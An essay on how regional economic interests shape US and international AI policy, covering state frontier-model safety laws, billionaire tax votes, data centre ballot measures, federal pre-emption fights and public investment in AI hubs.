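A region may be home to AI developers, host their data centres, or use AI without having many of either. The table shows which policies each kind of region would support if it backed whatever made its residents richer.

| Policy | Home of developers | Host of data centres | User region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules for leading developers | Against, because local companies bear the cost | Little at stake | In favour, because protection costs nothing locally |
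| Limits on data centres | Against | Against, if tax revenue outweighs the nuisance | In favour, if it shares the host's power grid |
| National taxes on AI wealth | Against | In favour | In favour |
| Pre-emption of state laws | In favour, if national rules are lighter | Against losing control over sites | Against losing its only say |

Many states contain all three kinds of region. Texas has a technology hub in Austin, one of the world's largest AI sites in Abilene, and many rural counties with neither.

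How hard people campaign for or against a policy also depends on how much each of them could gain or lose. If a national tax collected $10 billion from owners of AI companies, including $2.5 billion in the Bay Area, and the government divided the money equally among all Americans, the Bay Area would get back about $200 million because it has about 2% of the population. The region would lose an average of about $340 per resident, while people elsewhere would gain an average of about $7. The owners would pay the whole tax, so they would have far more reason to campaign than people who would gain only $7.

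### Why developers' home states regulate them

California has done the opposite of what the table predicts. It has 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). Yet it passed the country's first safety law for frontier models, the most capable AI systems. New York followed in December 2025 with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

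California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison of the California and New York laws by the law firm Cooley. Both laws define large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

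These states can regulate developers partly because a company can't escape the rules by leaving. New York's act applies to models developed, deployed or operated in the state, so if OpenAI moved every employee to Texas, it would still have to comply or give up its New York customers. A company that left California would also lose the advantages of the Bay Area cluster, and complying with SB 53 costs little by comparison. StateScoop, a news site on state government, reports that critics of SB 53 warned it could drive AI development out of California.

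Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's AI transparency law, and Meta called it a step in the right direction, while the state's Chamber of Commerce and two technology business groups opposed it, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. A company that already publishes safety plans gives up little when the law requires its rivals to do the same.

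Local voters may also be less grateful to the industry than its tax payments would suggest, because many face higher rents or have lost technology jobs. That could make regulation popular, though neither safety law addresses rents or jobs. San Francisco's politicians also disagreed with each other. Its state senator, Scott Wiener, wrote both SB 53 and a stricter bill before it. Nancy Pelosi, who represented the city in Congress, opposed the stricter bill.

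### How the laws became weaker

That earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required safety tests before a model's release and held developers accountable for harm, according to The Hill. Newsom vetoed it in 2024 after heavy lobbying from Silicon Valley.

New York's act went through a similar process after legislators passed it. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing its text with an almost word-for-word copy of SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that lobbyists had argued that companies needed the same rules in every state. The bill's sponsors won back some provisions, including a short deadline for reporting incidents. The table is based on Cooley's comparison.

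| Provision | New York's original act | New York's act as amended in March 2026 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | No |
| Highest fine for a first violation | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Highest fine for later violations | $30 million | $3 million | $1 million |
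| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every 16 minutes, so the fines alone would hardly deter a leading developer. Self-interest is therefore a better predictor of how strict these laws are than of whether they exist.

Illinois, which has few leading developers, has gone further than either state. On 6 July 2026 its governor signed a similar law that also requires a yearly independent audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. This fits the idea that a state with less to lose will regulate more strictly. But the audits don't start until 2028, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes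 Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* also notes that OpenAI endorsed the bill, so Illinois was hardly acting against the industry. OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism", meaning that similar state laws add up to a national standard.

A state's governing party, as well as its industries, seems to affect whether it passes such a law. Democrats govern the three states that have done so, California, New York and Illinois. But Washington State, which also has a Democratic government and is home to Microsoft and Amazon, has not. Three cases are too few to separate the effects of party and industry.

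States with few AI developers have often regulated the products their residents use. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* describes a Georgia bill on chatbots, a Michigan bill to verify users' ages and limit what chatbots offer children, and a Missouri bill that would ban AI therapy chatbots. This pattern is consistent with self-interest, since such rules protect local families and impose most of their costs on companies elsewhere.

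Governments in Europe and China have been more protective of their developers. In November 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the general-purpose models that chatbots run on. They wanted companies to follow codes of conduct instead. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, two of Europe's few developers of such models. The final act kept binding rules, with stricter ones for the most powerful models.

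Shenzhen and Shanghai, both home to leading Chinese developers, adopted AI regulations in 2022 mainly to promote the industry. Local officials in China do not face competitive elections, and economic growth has long counted towards their promotion.

### Taxing the new wealth

In June 2026, San Francisco voters rejected Proposition D, which would have raised taxes on big businesses whose highest-paid executive earns at least 100 times as much as the median employee. The tax would have brought in over $250 million a year, according to *San Francisco's 'Overpaid CEO' Tax Quashed with Billionaire Help* (Kamisher and Carson, 2026). Two years of that revenue would have covered more than three-quarters of the city's $643 million deficit. Opponents argued that the tax would harm the city's recovery.

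Five months later, California voted on a much larger tax. Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of about 200 billionaires. Its main supporters expected it to raise about $100 billion over five years, mostly to offset federal cuts to health care, according to ABC News' *California's Prop 40 'billionaires' tax' measure is rejected, AP projects* (2026). That is about $2,500 per Californian. The tax would have covered fortunes enlarged by the AI boom, though it was not specific to AI.

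Newsom tried to persuade the health workers' union behind the measure to withdraw it, but the two sides could not agree before the June deadline, TIME (2026) reports. He argued that billionaires could avoid the tax by moving to another state. The measure was meant to prevent this by covering anyone who lived in California at the start of 2026. The California Budget & Policy Center, a research group, expected opponents to challenge that rule in court and warned that departures would also cost the state future income tax.

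Proposition 40, California's proposed 5% tax on billionaires, did better in San Francisco, which has a lot of AI wealth, than around Sacramento, which has much less. The measure lost statewide by 52.9% to 47.1%, according to Focal News' *California Voters Reject Landmark 5% Billionaire Tax as Prop. 40 Fails* (2026). It led in San Francisco with 52.8% of an early count, even though the city has more billionaires than any other in the state (KQED's *SF Has More Billionaires Than Any City in California*). Voters around Sacramento rejected it by a wide margin, according to Reese's *California's billionaire tax is failing* (2026).

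The results within San Francisco are more consistent with self-interest. Support was between 50% and 70% in areas such as the Mission District, Bayview and the Tenderloin, while opposition was strongest in some of the richest neighbourhoods, such as Pacific Heights. A developer's home region includes both owners and tenants, and has far more tenants than billionaires.

Opponents of Proposition 40, California's proposed billionaire tax, outspent supporters by more than ten to one, and the union behind the measure plans to try again in 2028, according to LAist's *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026). The main opposition group raised $333.1 million. Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave $102 million of it from an address in Reno, Nevada, and donors in three Bay Area cities (San Rafael, Redwood City and San Francisco) gave $107 million. The measure would have passed if about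 3% of voters had switched sides, so the spending could have decided the result, but we can't know how the vote would have gone without it.

Newsom has proposed a national tax on loans that billionaires take out against their assets. Billionaires could not avoid it by moving to Nevada, but California would have to share the revenue with the rest of the country. Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, supported Proposition 40 and hoped it would lead to a national wealth tax. In 2025 Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, which hosts chip plants and data centres, proposed another way to share the gains. AI companies would pay into an AI Horizon Fund to support workers and infrastructure.

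### Data centres on the ballot

Local opposition was stopping data centre projects well before the midterms. Data Center Watch, a project of the security company 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Later in 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large project, Google withdrew a proposal in Indianapolis, and Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin.

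The first statewide test of the issue was in Georgia, where voters elect the Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity prices. Republicans had controlled the commission for decades. In November 2025, after a series of price increases, Democrats won two of its five seats with more than 60% of the vote. A year later they took a third seat and the majority, according to the opinion article *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). Georgians across the state can see the costs of data centres in their electricity bills and vote for the people who set the rates.

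On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to CNBC figures quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of all votes went against the industry. Opponents of data centres won everywhere except Harwood, North Dakota.

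The 77% overstates opposition nationwide, because citizens' petitions put more than half of these measures on the ballot and towns with no organised opposition usually had no vote. The results still show that many possible hosts would give up the tax revenue.

Ten Ohio cities and villages voted to restrict large data centres, several by more than 70%. Two of them, Pataskala and Granville, are close to New Albany, where Meta is building one of the largest AI sites. Neighbouring towns can get the power lines and traffic without the property tax revenue. Harwood, a town of only about 800 people, is in the opposite position because a company is already building a $3 billion data centre there.

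Jay, Maine, also shows how much a project can mean to a town with few alternatives. In April 2026 the state legislature passed what would have been the country's first statewide moratorium on large data centres. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a proposed data centre that Jay wanted at its former paper mill. Maine has since elected Hannah Pingree, who has called for a pause on construction.

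Candidates for higher office also campaigned on data centres. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned them, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Of the 34 candidates who had won governorships by then, 32 supported stronger regulation and 12 supported bans or moratoria. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won governorships from Republicans in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Nevada and Iowa.

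In Texas, the Democratic campaigns linked data centres to rural decline. James Talarico, who won a US Senate seat, wants data centres to lose their state sales-tax exemption, which will cost an estimated $3.3 billion. Clayton Tucker, the new agriculture commissioner, said ranchers everywhere worried about their water. An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters compared the tax breaks with their closing schools, and that data centres "felt like kicking rural Texas while they were down". This resembles the resentment Rodríguez-Pose describes among people who feel that their region does not matter.

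But these victories do not prove that data centres decided the elections. Democrats did well across the country, and data centres were not among the top issues for most voters. The issue also did not divide the parties neatly. Wisconsin's governor-elect, the Democrat David Crowley, at first opposed a moratorium but changed his mind under pressure from his Republican opponent.

A similar revolt took place several years earlier in Zeewolde, a Dutch farming town east of Amsterdam. The town council approved Meta's plan for a huge data centre there in December 2021. Three months later, a local party that opposed the project won the most votes in the council election, and Meta abandoned the site that summer. The national government had already paused new hyperscale data centres while it wrote stricter rules. Local opposition to data centres therefore does not depend on American party politics.

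### Who gets to make the rules

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort in the Senate, where a later version tied the restriction to federal broadband money. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to remove the restriction, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so.

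Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, proposed the amendment, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, joined her. Tennessee has a large music industry and had passed a law in 2024 against using AI to imitate a performer's voice without permission. It therefore had a regional interest in keeping state powers, though this had nothing to do with data centres or AI developers.

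A 99 to 1 vote provides little evidence about how regional interests differ, because senators from every kind of region voted the same way. Even Cruz voted to delete the provision once it was certain to fail.

President Trump then tried to limit state laws without Congress. In a December 2025 order, he threatened states with federal lawsuits and the loss of some broadband funding, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

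The funding threat is strongest against the wrong states. West Virginia's original share of the main broadband programme was about $680 per resident, compared with about $34 in New York, because the programme favours places with poor connections. New York can risk losing the money much more easily than a rural state can, although New York has far more AI developers to regulate. (The order covers only part of each state's share.)

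Some Republican governors disagreed, with Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah both defending their states' right to regulate AI, especially to protect children. The order made some concessions to such views, directing officials to draft a national law that would leave states free to protect children and, for the most part, to decide on data centres.

The White House published its recommendations for that law in March 2026. KPMG, an accounting firm, said it was still unclear whether the federal government would challenge the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

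Two later drafts in Congress offered national safety rules in exchange for pre-emption. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from southern California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, proposed a three-year limit on state laws (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The limit would apply to laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. California would lose much of its power over developers, while Missouri could probably keep a chatbot law that governs a product's use.

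A Senate draft from September would go further on safety, giving AI companies a legal duty of care and letting the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A region with few developers could gain more than it loses if the national rules are strict, since its own legislature has little expertise in testing advanced models.

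### Where sponsors and campaign money come from

The main sponsors of strict AI rules only loosely fit the theory that regional interests determine national AI policy. If that theory were right, supporters of strict rules would come mainly from places without AI developers.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Bar state AI laws, 2025 | Ted Cruz (Republican) | Texas |
| Delete that provision, 2025 | Marsha Blackburn (Republican), Maria Cantwell (Democrat) | Tennessee, Washington State |
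| Require federal tests of advanced AI, 2025 | Josh Hawley (Republican), Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Missouri, Connecticut |
| National safety rules with a three-year limit on state laws, 2026 | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Southern California, Massachusetts |
| Ban superintelligent AI, 2026 | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Vermont, Texas |

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw AI far more capable than people and pause the development of advanced AI. It would do the most economic damage to the Bay Area and almost none to Vermont, which Sanders represents. His position probably reflects ideology more than Vermont's economy, since he has campaigned for decades against concentrated wealth and supported California's billionaire tax even though Vermont would have received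 none of the money. Casar introduced the bill even though he represents Austin, which Brookings ranks among the leading AI metros.

The industry's campaign money shows a clearer regional pattern. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Its main donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, both in the Bay Area. The super PAC's network spent millions of dollars on races from South Carolina to Arizona, which means donors in developers' home regions are trying to influence who represents other regions.

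Ruddock argues that this money achieved little in November. But super PACs often support candidates who are likely to win anyway, so election results are a poor measure of their influence. Developers also disagree with each other, so people in the same city and industry were paying for opposing campaigns. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safety rules.

### Regional interests or general concern?

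Concern about AI could simply be common everywhere. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. Gallup found the same year that 80% of Americans, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans, wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. With differences this small, party affiliation can explain little of the support for safety rules in general.

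Polls are less useful for comparing regions because they include few people from each one. A survey of 1,000 Americans includes about 200 rural residents, so its margin of error for them is about 7 percentage points. It includes about 20 people from the Bay Area, with a margin of about 22 points, so it could miss even a large difference between the Bay Area and the rest of the country.

Rural opposition alone cannot explain national opposition to local AI data centres. In March 2026, Gallup found that 71% of Americans opposed building one in their area. About 20% of the population is rural, by the Census Bureau's definition. Even if every rural resident were opposed, about 64% of people in cities and suburbs, taken together, would also have to be opposed for the national figure to reach 71%.

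Virginia, the leading host state for data centres, shows how experience with them may change opinion. In a *Washington Post*–Schar School poll in 2023, 69% of Virginia voters said they would be comfortable with a new data centre in their community. By 2026 only 35% said so. National opinion was also turning against data centres, so hosting them may not have caused the fall, but decades of tax revenue did not prevent it.

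There is little direct evidence on whether local exposure to AI changes people's views on policy. In three survey experiments for *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), the political scientist Baobao Zhang told American workers how automation was affecting jobs. They became more convinced that automation was a threat, but their views on welfare, immigration and trade did not change. People in a region whose office jobs disappear might react more strongly than people who read about job losses in a survey. Studies of Chinese import competition suggest they would, though voters mostly blamed trade and immigration.

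General concern about AI explains support for safety rules better than regional interests, since that support appears in both parties and in states with and without AI developers. Regional interests explain more about views on data centres and taxes, where people can see who gains. They also help explain why lawmakers weakened safety rules that most voters wanted. Companies that would have to pay for audits follow the details of an audit requirement, which mildly worried voters rarely do.

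### Can public investment win support?

Governments could also give more regions a stake in AI. The largest American attempt is the Tech Hubs programme, which Congress created in 2022 to develop technology industries outside the established centres. Congress authorised $10 billion over five years but provided only a small part of that.

In 2024 the Commerce Department awarded $504 million to 12 hubs, an average of $42 million each. Tulsa, Oklahoma, received $51 million to develop drones and other autonomous systems. In January 2025 the department chose six more hubs to share $210 million, but the new administration cancelled those awards in May and announced a new competition.

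These sums are small for the task. In 2019, Atkinson and colleagues proposed spending about $100 billion over ten years on eight to ten metro "growth centers", with a similar aim. The financing deal for one Meta data-centre site in Louisiana was worth more than 50 times the 12 hub awards combined. Most of the hub money has been available for only about two years, which is too short to judge its effect on local incomes.

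Other programmes spread AI research to more places. Since 2020 the National Science Foundation has set up AI institutes that each receive about $20 million over five years, including one at Iowa State University that works on farming. New York is building a public computing centre in Buffalo, an old industrial city, for a group of universities called Empire AI. Such projects bring some research jobs, but graduates can still leave for the Bay Area.

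European evidence suggests that regional spending can change votes under some conditions. Albanese, Barone and de Blasio compared similar Italian towns on either side of the boundary for generous EU funding and found less support for populist parties on the side that received more. But Crescenzi, Di Cataldo and Giua found that in Britain, EU money reduced the Leave vote in the Brexit referendum only where the local job market had also improved.

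If AI programmes work the same way, their effect on votes will depend on how many local people get better jobs. Data centres provide few such jobs, which is a problem for Britain's AI Growth Zones and China's inland hubs. Training programmes and help for local firms that want to use AI could reach more residents for the same money, although neither has yet been shown to change votes on AI policy.
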